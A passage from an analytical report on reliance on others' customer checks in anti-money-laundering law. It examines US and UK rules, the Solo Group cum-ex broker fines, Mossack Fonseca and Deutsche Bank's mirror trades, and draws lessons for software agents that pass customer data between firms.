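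SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argues for the arrangement in its *Request for No-Action Relief under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (2018). Advisers often deal with the customer most directly and are best placed to get documents from her. They are also often reluctant to let a securities broker contact her, because they regard the broker as a competitor. Many had set up AML programmes voluntarily. In SIFMA's view, making both firms identify the same person would waste money.

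The staff did not simply drop the missing half of the condition. They attached further terms to the letter in 2016, and the version in force since then puts a good deal in its place. The securities broker should investigate the adviser at the outset, in proportion to the money laundering risk that the adviser and its customers present, and update that work as appropriate. The adviser must promise by contract to:

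- run an AML programme that meets the statutory standard, and keep it up to date;
- carry out the agreed checks to the standard the law sets;
- tell the securities broker promptly about suspicious activity it notices while making them;
- certify every year that its promises still hold;
- hand over its records of the checks to the authorities on request.

This is a more demanding contract than paragraph (a)(6) requires of a bank's source, above all because of the duty to pass on suspicions.

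American firms have managed without half of the regulated-source condition for two decades, but this does not show that the condition is unnecessary. The SEC letters and SIFMA's request contain no figures on how often advisers' checks fail. An adviser that breaks a promise to a securities broker has broken a contract, but the broker may not be keen to enforce it because it depends on advisers to bring it customers. A supervisor has no such reason to hold back. The SEC supervises advisers for other purposes, but it has no AML programme rule to examine them against until the FinCEN rule takes effect.

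The history does show that regulators have relaxed the condition unevenly under commercial pressure. Under the 2026 stablecoin proposal, an issuer that chose state supervision would have the same identification duties as one under a federal regulator, but other issuers still could not rely on its checks because its supervisor is not federal. An investment adviser with no AML programme duty can thus be an acceptable source for a securities broker, while a stablecoin issuer with a full set of duties could not be one for its competitors. If the condition is meant to ensure that somebody inspects the source's identity checks, these results are the opposite of what it should produce.

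None of this would excuse C for relying on deployer A, which no financial regulator supervises. The more promising route is for C to treat A's message as evidence and judge it for itself. C would then be making its own check with A's material, and would be responsible for having trusted it. The bank rule already allows banks to verify identity by comparing information with outside sources. In the stablecoin proposal, FinCEN and the agencies add that a state's mobile driving licence could count as an identity document, and that a private issuer's digital credential could be an acceptable way to verify identity if it suited the level of risk.

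### Metropolitan Commercial Bank and its card partner

American supervisors are strict when the reliance clause does not apply. Metropolitan Commercial Bank, in New York, issued prepaid cards through MovoCash, a non-bank company that managed the card programme. In 2020 fraudsters opened card accounts and used them to collect unemployment benefits from state governments. According to the Federal Reserve's order, as reported in regreport.info's *Fed* (2023), they collected more than $300 million, of which about $200 million was still missing.

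The Federal Reserve (2023) found that Metropolitan had violated the identification rule by opening accounts through a third party without adequate procedures for verifying each applicant's true identity, and fined the bank about $14.5 million. New York's financial regulator imposed a further $15 million penalty. According to the law firm Willkie (2023), the bank stopped creating new cards within days of receiving information about New York's benefit payments into the accounts, and dropped MovoCash in August 2020. It eventually blocked or closed a third of the fraudulent accounts. American Banker reports that New York's regulator blamed the bank for not acting sooner.

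The arrangement was outsourcing, with MovoCash in the position of the car dealer in the 2003 explanation. The Federal Reserve's order, *In the Matter of Metropolitan Commercial Bank*, describes MovoCash as a "third-party program manager" and cites deficiencies in how the bank managed the risks of using third parties. It holds Metropolitan to the basic duty to have procedures that let it form a reasonable belief about who its customers are. A better contract or a yearly certificate would probably not have excused the bank, because a non-bank card manager does not appear to be the federally regulated institution that paragraph (a)(6) requires.

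The case does not show how generously a supervisor would treat a bank that did meet the conditions. It is still the closer precedent for software agents, because a bank that lets a technology company's agent collect and check applicants' details has an arrangement much like Metropolitan's. Such a bank should expect to be held responsible for every account the agent opens.

### Use, clarity and the unpaid loss

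Some evidence suggests that excusing careful firms encourages reliance. SIFMA told the SEC in 2018 that securities firms continued to rely on the staff's letter, and the industry's request to renew it suggests that firms found it useful. British tax advisers, who stay liable for the other firm's mistakes, told their government that very few of them rely on anyone. The comparison is loose, though, because investment advisers have a commercial reason to keep securities brokers away from their clients, which would encourage reliance under almost any liability rule. The authorities also seem unsure how popular reliance is, since they asked the public in the stablecoin proposal how likely issuers would be to use it.

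The American rule is clear in one respect, because C can find out before accepting any customers whether its source qualifies and whether the papers are complete. Reasonableness is harder to determine. The 2016 SEC terms partly define it by requiring an investigation of the source in proportion to the risk, but they come from a staff letter about advisers. The letter states only a position on enforcement, and the staff can withdraw it.

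The rule excuses a bank with its supervisor but does not cover the bank's losses. Suppose the first bank never looked at a passport, and an impostor who has opened an account there in Amara's name uses that relationship to borrow $8,000 from C. C has its contract and its certificate, and its reliance was reasonable, so its supervisor excuses it. But Amara did not borrow the money and the impostor has gone, so C can only try to recover it through a contract claim against the first bank. If the first bank has failed, C bears the loss. Excusing C does little damage in a case like this, because the risk of losing $8,000 still gives C a reason to care who its customers are.

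Now suppose the impostor uses the account at C to receive stolen benefits, as the fraudsters did at Metropolitan. The money belongs to a state government, so C loses nothing when it leaves. The threat of a penalty was C's main reason to look harder, and the release removes that threat. The first bank's supervisor can still punish that bank for failures in its own AML programme, but if the bank is insolvent there may be nobody left to punish. Under the British rule, the supervisor could still penalise C. The American release therefore weakens C's incentive most when outsiders bear the loss, as they usually do in money laundering.

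A penalty would not have repaid those outsiders anyway. The fines on Metropolitan came to only about 15 per cent of the missing $200 million. Anyone who wants their money back has to rely on private law, and nothing in the 2003 explanation suggests that the release protects a bank from private claims. The agencies described the release as a way to satisfy the bank's obligations "under the rule". When one commenter asked for protection against state regulators and borrowers if a bank closed an account it could not verify, the agencies replied that they had no statutory basis for creating such protection. Amara could therefore still sue C for carelessness after C's supervisor had excused it. C would presumably offer the same contract and certificate as evidence of reasonable care, and a court would have to decide how much they prove when nobody had looked at the passport.

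## The Solo Group brokers: certificates accepted in place of checks

In 2014 and 2015, six London brokers took on many clients introduced by the Solo Group, four regulated firms under one owner. Solo supplied documents about the clients and, for many of them, certificates stating that it had made the required checks. British law allowed the brokers to rely on those checks but left them liable if the checks were inadequate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, later fined all six. Its notices describe in detail how the brokers used facts that Solo had gathered.

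### The trades and the tax reclaims

Denmark and Belgium deduct tax from a dividend before the shareholder receives it. A foreign shareholder can sometimes reclaim that tax under a treaty. The shareholder supports the claim with a slip from its custodian, the firm that holds its shares. The slip certifies that the shareholder owned the shares on the right date and received the dividend with tax deducted.

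The Solo Group, owned by the British trader Sanjay Shah, acted as custodian for the clients it introduced. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2021) on Sapien Capital, one of the brokers, the clients placed very large orders for Danish and Belgian shares just before dividends fell due and reversed them over the following days or weeks. In some cases they then used Solo's slips to reclaim tax. The FCA found no evidence that the clients owned the shares or that Solo held them. For 2014 and 2015, it attributed about £899 million of Danish reclaims and £188 million of Belgian reclaims to the Solo Group. Denmark paid about £846 million and Belgium about £42 million.

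The brokers executed the orders. From 2015, they used an electronic platform that a Solo-linked company had developed, on which Solo's clients traded only with each other.

### The 2007 rule and the introduction certificate

Regulation 17 of the Money Laundering Regulations 2007 let a firm rely on another for any customer due diligence measure if the other firm consented. The relying firm remained liable, as it does under today's rule. The source could be a bank or other authorised financial firm, a supervised accountant or lawyer, or an equivalent business abroad. Industry guidance added that the relying firm should know who the customer was and what level of checks the source had made, and should have confirmation that the source understood its obligation to supply copies of the evidence on request.

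An introduction certificate was a standard form in which one authorised firm stated that it had carried out CDD on a client and authorised another firm to rely on that. The certificates Solo sent to Bastion Capital, another of the brokers, gave the names and addresses of the client and its owners, listed the directors, and stated that Solo had made the appropriate checks. They also stated that the certificate did not affect Bastion's own responsibility to comply with the AML rules.

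Regulation 17 covered only CDD. Assessing the client's risk and monitoring its trades were separate duties, so a certificate could not satisfy them. Under the guidance, firms also should not use a single factor to decide whether to rely on a source. Besides the source's regulated status, they could consider its disciplinary record, the type of customer, the sums involved and any bad experience of dealing with the source.

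Solo met the formal conditions. The FCA had authorised all four of its firms, and a firm that signs such a certificate consents to being relied on. So although the brokers made a mistake, the law did not exclude Solo as a source.

### How Sapien took on 166 clients in three months

Sapien had 30 to 40 active clients and added three or four in a busy month. It met Solo three times in late 2014 and was unsure after each meeting what the work would be. At the end of January 2015 it learned that Solo would introduce about 160 clients, who would place orders of more than €100 million, and that it could expect €600,000 to €700,000 a year in fees. It then learned that the business was seasonal, running from February to August or September, so slow checks would cost it much of the first year's income. Between 10 February and 30 April it accepted 166 clients without meeting any of them.

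The clients all sent the same email, asking for brokerage services and authorising a named Solo firm to release their documents. Some named the wrong Solo firm. Sapien did not ask why 166 supposedly separate entities had written identical messages, or why some did not know which firm was their custodian.

Forty clients gave identical answers to the main questions on Sapien's standard form. Each expected to make 25 trades of €100 million, €2.5 billion in all, and stated that its net worth was below €2 million. The clients were American 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that people pay into through an employer, subject to annual limits. The FCA calculated that contributions for someone aged 30 in 1999 could have totalled at most $746,000 by 2015, including the maximum from an employer. Sapien had never dealt with such plans and made no enquiries about them.

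Fifteen people controlled all 166 clients, and three of them managed more than 100. An identity document showed that the sole beneficiary of one pension plan was a 19-year-old college student, who was also the sole beneficiary of four others. A former Solo employee owned four Malaysian companies on the list, and his CV was in the documents Solo supplied.

Some of these problems were visible only to someone who compared the files. One email asking for brokerage services is unremarkable, but 166 copies of it are suspicious. A software agent that opens accounts one at a time, with no memory of earlier applicants, could process all 166 without detecting the repetition. Other problems were visible in a single file. Anyone who read both answers on one form could have seen that a plan worth less than €2 million can't plausibly trade €2.5 billion of shares.

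### What the certificates replaced

Sapien told the FCA that it had reviewed the documents for identification purposes only. It did not consider whether the rest of the file made sense. So it could confirm the student's name and date of birth from an identity document without asking how a 19-year-old came to have five pension plans and trade as a professional.

Even the identity check was poor. In March 2015 Sapien noticed that the signature on one client's passport did not match the signatures on its other forms. It told Solo and had the client sign the forms again, but did not ask for an explanation. Sapien called the mismatch a "touchy subject" in internal messages. The new signatures made the file consistent but did not establish who had signed the first set.

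Sapien's own policy required a risk assessment of every client. The FCA found that Sapien made none for the Solo clients and relied on Solo's certificates instead. The certificates recorded only that Solo had made its checks. Sapien still had to judge for itself what the results meant for the business it was about to do.

The law required Sapien to run enhanced checks on any client it had not met in person, which meant all 166 clients. Sapien's written procedures left out that requirement and called for extra checks only when a risk assessment showed a higher risk. Sapien made no risk assessments, so nothing triggered the extra checks, and it did not investigate where any client's money came from.

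Some clients then complained that the form was too long. Sapien did not ask why they objected. It cut the form from 12 or 13 pages to one, removing the questions about assets, turnover, net worth, source of funds, and the number and size of trades. The answers to these questions had exposed the contradiction in the forty completed forms, but the other 126 clients never had to give them.

The shorter form also gave Sapien no expected level of trading to compare later orders with, and Sapien did not monitor for money laundering anyway. One client from the Cayman Islands appeared to trade about £1.3 billion of shares in three days in July 2015. In a September call about unpaid fees, its owner told a Sapien employee that his companies had no bank accounts, and the employee did not ask how they had paid for the shares.

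The FCA did not consider the breaches deliberate or reckless. Sapien believed it did not need to ask about the source of funds because it held no client money and had Solo's certificates. It was also reassured that the four Solo firms and the five other brokers in the trading were all registered with the FCA. TJM, one of those five, was reassured that a broker it thought reputable was taking part, and assumed that this broker had done its own due diligence. Each broker's presence made the arrangement look safer to the others, although none of them had checked the clients properly. Software agents could give each other the same false assurance if they treat other agents' earlier acceptance of a record as evidence that it is correct.

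### A source with an interest in the answer

Solo gave Sapien certificates for companies owned by former Solo employees. The FCA concluded that Solo could not give an unbiased view of these clients. Regulation 17 did not require the source to be independent of the customer, and the current British rule doesn't either.

The threat of punishment by a supervisor works best against carelessness, because a careless source gains little from its mistakes. Solo needed brokers to accept its clients so that the trades could go ahead and support the tax reclaims. It stood to gain far more from a quick approval than from an ordinary client introduction.

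The conflict was clearest when Solo vouched for its owner. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) on Bastion, in June 2014 Solo pressed the broker to accept several clients urgently. One was Ganymede, Shah's Cayman Islands company, and others belonged to current or former Solo staff. Documents for the last of these clients reached Bastion at 9.16am on 18 June. That afternoon Ganymede sold about 4 million shares in a German company to six of the other new clients at €160.10 each, then bought them all back within about an hour and a half at €160.97. The six clients gained the €3.4 million that Ganymede lost. Similar trades over four days brought Ganymede's losses to €22.7 million. The FCA saw no apparent purpose in the trades except to move money from Shah's company to his associates.

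Bastion could have seen the connection, because its documents named Shah as Ganymede's sole director and shareholder. Amara's chain contains a milder conflict of the same kind. If deployer B, the broker, earns a commission only when deployer C opens her account, B benefits when her income looks high and her documents look complete. C could confirm that B is properly regulated and still miss this conflict unless it also knew how B is paid.

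### What the other brokers did with Solo's material

Three other brokers handled Solo's material in slightly different ways. The penalties below are the final amounts, after discounts for settling.

| Broker | Solo clients accepted | Use of Solo's material | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | 166 | Read the files for identification only; used certificates instead of risk assessments | £178,000 |
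| Sunrise | 142 | Received client documents but did not analyse them | £642,400 |
| TJM | 311 | Checked identity from the files at first; later accepted 73 certificates in one day | £2,038,700 |
| Bastion | 327 | Accepted certificates instead of files for about a third of clients | £2,452,700 |

Sunrise Brokers resembled Sapien most closely. *Cum-ex trading*, a summary of the case by the law firm Ashurst, reports that Sunrise did not analyse the clients' documents, follow up warning signs in them or assess any client's risk. According to the FCA, Sunrise also executed one trade for a client introduced by Solo at nearly twice the market price without raising any concern.

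TJM's written procedure for Solo's clients included the note "we rely on Solo for the US KYC". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) on TJM describes an 18-year-old college student with five pension plans, quite possibly the same student as in Sapien's files. The questionnaires TJM received for all five plans gave an annual income of £750,000, net assets of £4.6 million and a source of funds that included "20+ years of working". The FCA found no sign that TJM queried any of this.

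The same person represented about 50 other Solo clients. For 25 of them, TJM received questionnaires with nearly identical answers, even for income and net assets. For nearly all the rest, it received certificates stating that Solo had made the checks. TJM ignored the repeated answers, but a reviewer could have found them later in its files. The certificates did not show what any client had answered, so a reviewer could not have used them to find similar repetition.

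On one occasion, in March 2014, TJM's staff rightly asked how a client that had existed for only a few weeks, with share capital of £50,000 and assets of £200,000, could trade millions of pounds' worth of shares. TJM told one of them to follow up with Solo, the custodian, with a "light touch", but it is unclear whether anyone did. TJM then decided that the client must have enough money, because it understood that Solo accepted nobody with less than £5 million. It went on to execute about £2.6 billion of purported trades for this client.

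Google DeepMind researchers have proposed that software agents stop and query doubtful requests. TJM's experience suggests that it matters a good deal whom the agent asks. If anyone had followed up with Solo, the answer would have come from the firm that wanted the client accepted. A bank statement, or an enquiry to someone unconnected with Solo, would have been a better test.

In March 2015 TJM's compliance consultant also warned it, after reviewing a sample of the files, that all the Solo clients were high-risk and that it needed to classify them formally. TJM began screening names against sanctions lists but still did not assess each client. On 6 August it accepted Solo's certificates for 73 more clients, and it was trading for some of them the next day. These certificates covered the source of funds and ongoing monitoring as well as identity, although TJM still had to do its own monitoring.

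On the same day, Solo sent Bastion certificates for 74 clients. Bastion asked for the underlying files, as a careful relying firm should, but the FCA saw no evidence that it received any. Bastion accepted some of the clients that day anyway. Its right to ask for evidence protected nobody because it did not wait for the reply. A software agent could easily have a rule against opening an account until the documents arrive, though its deployer would have to accept the delay.

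Bastion also held the identity document of an 18-year-old student with five pension plans. It did not look into how he could afford to trade, because he had been "qualified by an FCA firm". Bastion relied on Solo to classify its clients as professional investors, although FCA rules required Bastion to make that judgement itself. Its compliance adviser had wrongly told it that this was allowed. When Solo did not answer its request for confirmation, Bastion wrote that it would assume the clients were professionals unless it heard otherwise.

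The FCA brought two more Solo cases in 2025. Neopay's *FCA fines Arian Financial LLP £288,962.53 for failings relating to cum-ex trading* reports that Arian admitted liability and challenged only the size of its fine. A tribunal reduced the fine from £744,745 by deducting certain fees Arian had paid away, but agreed with the FCA about how serious the misconduct was. In the last case, Mako also failed to recognise warning signs in the Solo trades, according to Hedgeweek's *FCA concludes cum-ex probe with £1.66m fine for trading firm*.

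### Why liability did not make the brokers careful

All six brokers were liable for bad checks, and Solo reminded Bastion of this in the certificates, but it seems to have had little effect on how they behaved.

One reason is that the brokers did not expect to lose anything if the clients were not genuine. They held no client money, and Sapien and Bastion thought the size of the trades was a matter for the custodian. The losses fell on the Danish and Belgian treasuries. The fees were also attractive. TJM had been losing £20,000 to £25,000 a month without the Solo business, which came to provide about 41 per cent of its revenue.

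The penalties were also late and fairly small. The FCA fined Sapien more than five years after the trading ended, and took back only the firm's net gain because it accepted that a larger fine would make the firm insolvent. TJM and Bastion were already in liquidation when the FCA fined them, so their creditors may have borne much of the cost. The six fines total about £7.3 million, less than 1 per cent of the £888 million the two tax authorities paid out.

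The evidence suggests only that legal responsibility has a weak effect when the relying firm expects no loss of its own and punishment is years away. It does not show that excusing careful firms, as the United States does, would have worked better. The American rule would probably not have helped these brokers, because it requires reliance to be reasonable in the circumstances, which here included forty identical forms.

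It is also hard to say how much loss better checks by one broker would have prevented, because Solo could have sent the orders to another broker, and the loss also depended on tax officials paying the reclaims. The FCA fined the brokers for exposing themselves to the risk of financial crime, and did not find that any particular failed check caused a particular payment.

The cases can't show how often introduction certificates fail, because the FCA publishes notices about firms it punishes. It has no reason to publish one about a broker that turned Solo away, or about the many certificates that honest firms may have given for real clients. Coverage of the scheme itself looks more complete, since the FCA's analysis of the trading covered six brokers and it fined six. But Solo chose whom to approach, and it may have preferred small firms that needed the income. All six also dealt with the same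 dishonest introducer, so they are closer to one case than to six independent ones. Sapien, Sunrise, TJM and Bastion settled, so no tribunal tested the FCA's account of what they did.

The notices do strongly support a narrower conclusion, that rules securing access to evidence would not have been enough. Sapien had an eligible, regulated source and files that contained many of the warning signs, but nobody there had the job of working out what the evidence meant, and it accepted every client.

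### The courts in Denmark and London

Investment International's *Danish tax authority loses £1.4bn hedge fund lawsuit in London* reports that Dubai extradited Shah to Denmark in 2023 and that a Danish court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2024. He was appealing when the London court ruled against the Danish tax authority's attempt to recover its money in 2025.

The tax authority, SKAT, had sued Shah, Solo and many others in London for about £1.4 billion, alleging that they had misled it into paying refunds between mid-2012 and mid-2015. The Commercial Court ruled against SKAT on 2 October 2025 in *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). According to Hedgeweek's *Danish tax authority loses $1.9bn London cum-ex tax fraud case*, the judge held that none of the more than 4,000 refund claims was valid under Danish law, but called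 SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". SKAT said it would appeal.

SKAT could not recover the money merely by showing that it had paid invalid claims. It argued that the claims carried false implied statements and that it had paid because of them. According to 3VB, barristers' chambers that acted for some of the defendants, the court found that the defendants had not made the implied statements or intended SKAT to rely on them, and that SKAT had not paid because of them. In a legal commentary, Gailani and Martin call the judgment a reminder of how hard fraud is to prove, even against a dishonest defendant.

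SKAT was a relying party too, since it paid claims based on documents that other people had prepared. The judgment suggests that a relying party is in a weak position if it accepts such a document without finding out exactly what the sender is vouching for. A broker with an introduction certificate would at least have an express statement that Solo had made the checks, although it would still have to show that it acted on that statement. Deployer C would have no such statement if it received only a list of facts about Amara. If her date of birth was wrong and C sued deployer A for deceit, C would first have to persuade a court that by sending the date, A had implied that someone had checked it.

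## Mossack Fonseca and Deutsche Bank: files nobody held and checks nobody owned

The brokers that dealt with Solo had many of the files they failed to read. Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies, often did not know who owned the companies. It left finding out to the banks, lawyers and accountants who brought it the business. Deutsche Bank did have files on the customers who moved about $10 billion out of Russia through its London books, but each office involved could treat what was in those files as another office's responsibility.

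### Owners the firm could not name

A company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a British territory in the Caribbean, needs a registered agent, a licensed firm that represents it there. Mossack Fonseca did this work for thousands of companies and rarely dealt with their owners. A wealthy client would ask a bank or adviser for a company, and the bank or adviser would order one from Mossack Fonseca and remain the firm's contact. EuroLatam Lex's *Panama Papers*, a copy of a BBC report, says BVI law allowed such firms to rely on overseas intermediaries to check who the owners were.

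In March 2016 Mossack Fonseca discovered that someone had copied 11.5 million of its documents, the leak behind the Panama Papers. *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes a second leak, which covered the months that followed. In late March the firm told ICIJ that its due diligence often went beyond what the rules required. Two months after discovering the first leak, it could not identify the owners of more than 70 per cent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75 per cent of its 10,500 in Panama, about 28,000 companies in all.

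In April 2016 the Seychelles regulator asked who owned some of the 5,379 active companies that Mossack Fonseca had set up there. Staff admitted in emails to each other that they might not be able to answer, and discussed the risk of losing the right to operate in the country. One senior director wrote that relying on certain third parties to vouch for clients was a grey area and "could be considered a breach" of Seychelles law. Months later, an official audit found that the firm's Seychelles office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations.

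The firm also asked its intermediaries for the missing papers. A Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of its companies replied that a client had disappeared. A Florida lawyer complained that repeated requests, sometimes a day apart, made everyone look like amateurs. According to the firm's internal emails, an accountant in Uruguay refused when it suggested that he handwrite and backdate an ownership document. These emails show how requests can fail, but not what share of the intermediaries had kept proper records.

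Some of the burden fell on the people described in the records. Representatives of the actor Jackie Chan sent a scanned passport and a card statement to keep his companies open. A banker whose name appeared in the firm's records protested that he had never had anything to do with an offshore company. It is hard to show where such a name came from if nobody kept the documents supporting the entry.

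ICIJ's *BVI Hits Mossack Fonseca With Largest Fine Ever After Panama Papers Investigation* (2016) reports that the BVI regulator investigated for six months, inspected the firm's office and appointed an officer to monitor its operations. On 11 November 2016 it fined the firm's BVI company $440,000, or about $15 for each active company. The Government of the British Virgin Islands (2016) confirmed that this was the regulator's largest fine to date. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Enforcement Action* (2016) lists eight breaches, including failures to assess customers' risk, to update due diligence and to keep identity records. In one breach that directly concerns reliance, the firm had not ensured that anyone identified and verified clients whom third parties introduced in writing. The regulator did not say how many files were defective, so the evidence for the scale of the failure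 comes from the leaked documents.

In 2018 Mossack Fonseca's lawyer told ICIJ's partners that the firm defined its clients as the lawyers, bankers and accountants, and that it always knew what it had to know about the owners. By that definition, the firm could know every client and still not know who owned a company. Deployer C could make the same mistake if it checked that a message came from the broker's agent but never asked whether anyone had checked Amara.

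### What a right to copies is worth

A right to copies on request is useful only if the source has the documents and will send them. The relying firm can't know whether either is true until it asks. Mossack Fonseca seems to have made serious requests to many of its intermediaries only after the leak, when regulators were pressing it, clients were leaving and some intermediaries were furious with it. Earlier requests would have had a better chance of success, because an adviser still in touch with a client can usually get a missing passport copy.

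A firm can find large gaps in an introducer's records by requesting a few files at random. Suppose an introducer can produce papers for only 3 clients in 10, roughly the share of BVI companies whose owners Mossack Fonseca could name. If the firm requests five files, the chance that all five arrive is about 1 in 400.

The same test is poor at finding rare gaps. If an introducer lacks papers for 5 clients in 1,000, a sample of 20 files has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a gap, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 600 files. So sampling can show that a source keeps records, but it gives Amara little assurance that it has hers. It also has to cover each introducer separately, because a good result from a Geneva bank is not evidence about a lone adviser in another country.

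Mossack Fonseca had a commercial reason not to ask the intermediaries for papers, because such requests irritated them and they chose which firm to use. Between software agents, a request could cost almost nothing, so deployer C's agent could ask for the evidence behind every handoff. Deployer A would bear the expense, because it would have to keep the scan of Amara's passport as well as the date its assistant read from it.

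### What the British Virgin Islands changed

The first reform came before the leak. Trident Trust's *BVI Legislative Changes* (2015) reports that in October 2015 the government announced that, from 1 January 2016, introducers would have to give registered agents each owner's name, date of birth, address and nationality, "rather than providing it on request". Introducers also had to sign a fuller written agreement. The compliance firm Comsure explained that introducers could still keep the passport copies themselves if they supplied them on request and without delay.

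Registered agents had until the end of 2016 to collect the details for existing companies, a deadline the regulator later modified, according to Mondaq's *Extension of Compliance Period Under the Anti-Money Laundering Regulations 2008*. So in May 2016, Mossack Fonseca was not necessarily breaking the new rule whenever it could not name an older company's owner. But under the earlier arrangement, it should have been able to get the name by asking.

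Once the agent holds the basic details, it can answer a regulator's first question without writing to Geneva, and an empty field is easy to notice. But a name in the field may be wrong, and the introducer still holds the evidence that would show this.

The territory now requires agents to test whether introducers can produce that evidence. The BVI Financial Services Commission's *Mitigating Risks with Introduced Business Relationships* requires a firm to test each introducer at least once every three years, and more often if the introducer is high-risk. The firm must write a report giving the percentage of introduced customers whose papers it requested, what it asked for, the results and any follow-up. Introducers should ordinarily supply complete papers within 24 hours. If one cannot, the firm must consider remedies, including ending the relationship.

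The guidance is also more definite than British law on two points. An introducer may not rely on another third party, which rules out the chain of banks in which the middle one has no copy of the passport to show. And a firm should not accept an introducer if restrictions on sharing information would stop the BVI from meeting its obligations to foreign authorities. If an introducer drops a client, the firm must carry out full checks on that client itself.

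A missing record could go unnoticed for as long as three years, and the regulator gives no figures on how often introducers fail. It says almost 30 per cent of the territory's trust and company service providers still use introductions, and some get all their business this way. According to Maples Group's *BVI Business Companies Act and Beneficial Ownership Regime Changes in Force*, ownership information has been filed through the territory's online registry platform since January 2025, replacing an earlier secure search system. The authorities therefore don't have to wait for an intermediary to find a name, but the registry will still hold a false name if one was filed.

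### Ten billion dollars through London

In Deutsche Bank's mirror trades, a Russian company bought a block of well-known Russian shares from the bank's Moscow subsidiary for roubles. At the same time, a connected company outside Russia sold the same number of the same shares to Deutsche Bank in London for dollars. Together the two companies owned no more shares than before, but their money had left Russia and changed currency. The Moscow office took both orders and entered the second directly in London's trading books, a practice called remote booking.

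The FCA found that more than 2,400 of these trades moved more than $6 billion between April 2012 and October 2014. It also found over 3,400 trades, worth $3.8 billion, that each looked like one half of a mirror trade with the other half missing. It considered the pattern "highly suggestive of financial crime". The bank said it could not identify the purpose.

The FCA fined the bank £163,076,224 on 30 January 2017. On the same day, the bank agreed to pay the New York State Department of Financial Services $425 million under the *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39, 44 and 44-a*, because the dollar payments had passed through a subsidiary in New York. The New York regulator put the scheme's total at more than $10 billion and its start in 2011. It described the one-sided trades as almost entirely purchases, while the FCA called over 99 per cent of them sales. The two regulators may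 be describing the same trades from opposite sides, since a customer's sale is the bank's purchase.

Deutsche Bank (2017) announced both settlements the next day. The bank had reported the trades to the regulators itself. No tribunal tested the regulators' findings. The FCA found no evidence that senior management or any employee in Britain knew of the trading. The New York regulator concluded that traders in Moscow had knowingly helped, and that their supervisor appeared to have taken a bribe or other undisclosed payment.

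### Who was supposed to check the customers

The companies on the London side were customers of Deutsche Bank itself, so the bank had to make sure that someone checked them properly. Its own procedures gave the main responsibility to the London front office, the staff who deal with clients and trades. The FCA's findings show how the work was actually divided:

| Team | What it did when the London-side customers joined |
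|---|---|
| Moscow front office | Brought in the customers and collected their documents |
| Onboarding team for London, mostly in India | Checked that files were complete |
| London AML team | Reviewed none of them, because the bank had rated them low or medium risk |
| London front office | Took no part |

The London front office thought that the onboarding team gathered the information and decided whether to accept a customer. It also expected the AML team to do more than it did. For customers who were not high-risk, the AML team looked at only a sample of 10 files per business line each quarter, after the customers had joined. London left the monitoring of remotely booked trades to Moscow, where the staff responsible had no system that could show them the trades booked in London.

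These assumptions were wrong but easy to make, because each team existed and did some work on the files, and a London manager could have named a team for every task. In 2013 the bank's senior executive committee recognised that the front office did not understand its responsibility and began a global review, but the front office barely engaged with the review.

Low risk ratings made things worse. The bank did not classify Russia as a high-risk country, so customers who should have received closer scrutiny bypassed the AML team. Similarly, Sapien's extra checks had not started because its risk assessments were missing.

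Nobody read the files critically either. Deutsche Bank did not verify the passport copies of the supposed owners, and it accepted many of their CVs as evidence of where the money came from. None of the mirror-trading customers documented why it wanted a relationship with the bank. A completeness check could pass a file that contained a CV, even though the CV did not prove where the money came from.

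Checks on the people behind the customers failed in a different way. The mirror-trading companies were intermediaries that dealt for clients they did not name. The bank's policy let staff assume that a regulated intermediary had checked its clients, and rely on those checks. Outside the European Economic Area, British law allowed this only if the intermediary was under equivalent AML rules. The policy left out that condition, which Russia did not meet. The companies on the London side were not regulated, so the policy required checks on their clients, but nobody made those either.

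The bank also did not keep its customer information in one place. A customer could have a different identifier in each system, so staff could not connect trades with the file that was supposed to explain them. In 2014 the bank recognised that it had taken on about 5,000 active customers without following its own requirements. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, when the bank suspended one company for suspicious trading, a related company could join and continue the trading without raising an alarm.

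The law lets firms rely more easily on checks done within their own group, on the assumption that group companies share procedures and supervision. Deutsche Bank's group standards set only high-level minimums. Each division wrote its own procedures from them, and managers in Moscow concentrated on what the Russian authorities required. London therefore could not infer what Moscow had checked just because both belonged to the same group. The BVI Financial Services Commission now warns firms that group membership is not enough and that a group company must meet the same requirements as any other introducer.

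### An assurance that came back to its own bank

In January 2014 another European bank asked Deutsche Bank in London about a customer that had received $444 million from it in 2013 and a further $252 million that January. It asked whether there was any reason to think the payments were suspicious. The London office did not answer, even after a reminder in February. In March the European bank contacted another Deutsche Bank office, which learned from London that the Moscow office managed the relationship and forwarded the question to the front office there. According to the FCA, Moscow replied that the customer had been through the bank's checks and that there was no cause for concern.

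The New York State Department of Financial Services describes what appears to be the same enquiry. By its account, the person who answered was the Moscow supervisor suspected of taking payments, who had also been involved in preparing the files of companies in the scheme. Days earlier, an automatic alert had led Deutsche Bank's New York subsidiary to ask the European bank about the same customer. The European bank relied on what Moscow had told it and replied that it had no adverse information, so the answer New York received from an outside bank was based on the word of a Deutsche Bank colleague in Moscow.

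The European bank noticed that two parts of Deutsche Bank were telling it different things, and wrote to a senior compliance employee in New York. The employee never replied, and later said it was because of having "too many jobs".

Software agents could easily produce the same loop. To check Amara's income, deployer C's agent might ask another lender's agent, which then asks the broker's agent and gets the same figure the broker's agent had already sent to C. C would then have matching answers from two companies, both based on one entry in deployer A's record. The second answer adds confidence only if C can see where it came from.

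Other staff in the Moscow office tried to warn London. In December 2013 the subsidiary told the bank that quality control of its older customer files was "very formalistic with no substance". In August 2014 its settlement staff found and reported a mirror trade. Its AML team then told London that it was strongly convinced there was a money-laundering scheme. London's AML team learned that the two customers concerned had each made at least 900 transactions that year. It asked for the details, was told that compiling them by hand would be painful, and did not pursue the request. It closed the accounts in October but did not carry out a wider review, so it did not find the connected customers.

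In relying on Moscow, London gave weight to the front office, which earned commission on the trades, and too little weight to the settlement and compliance staff, who did not. The FCA put the commission at about €11 million, most of which the bank credited to Moscow.

### The different remedies for an outside and an inside source

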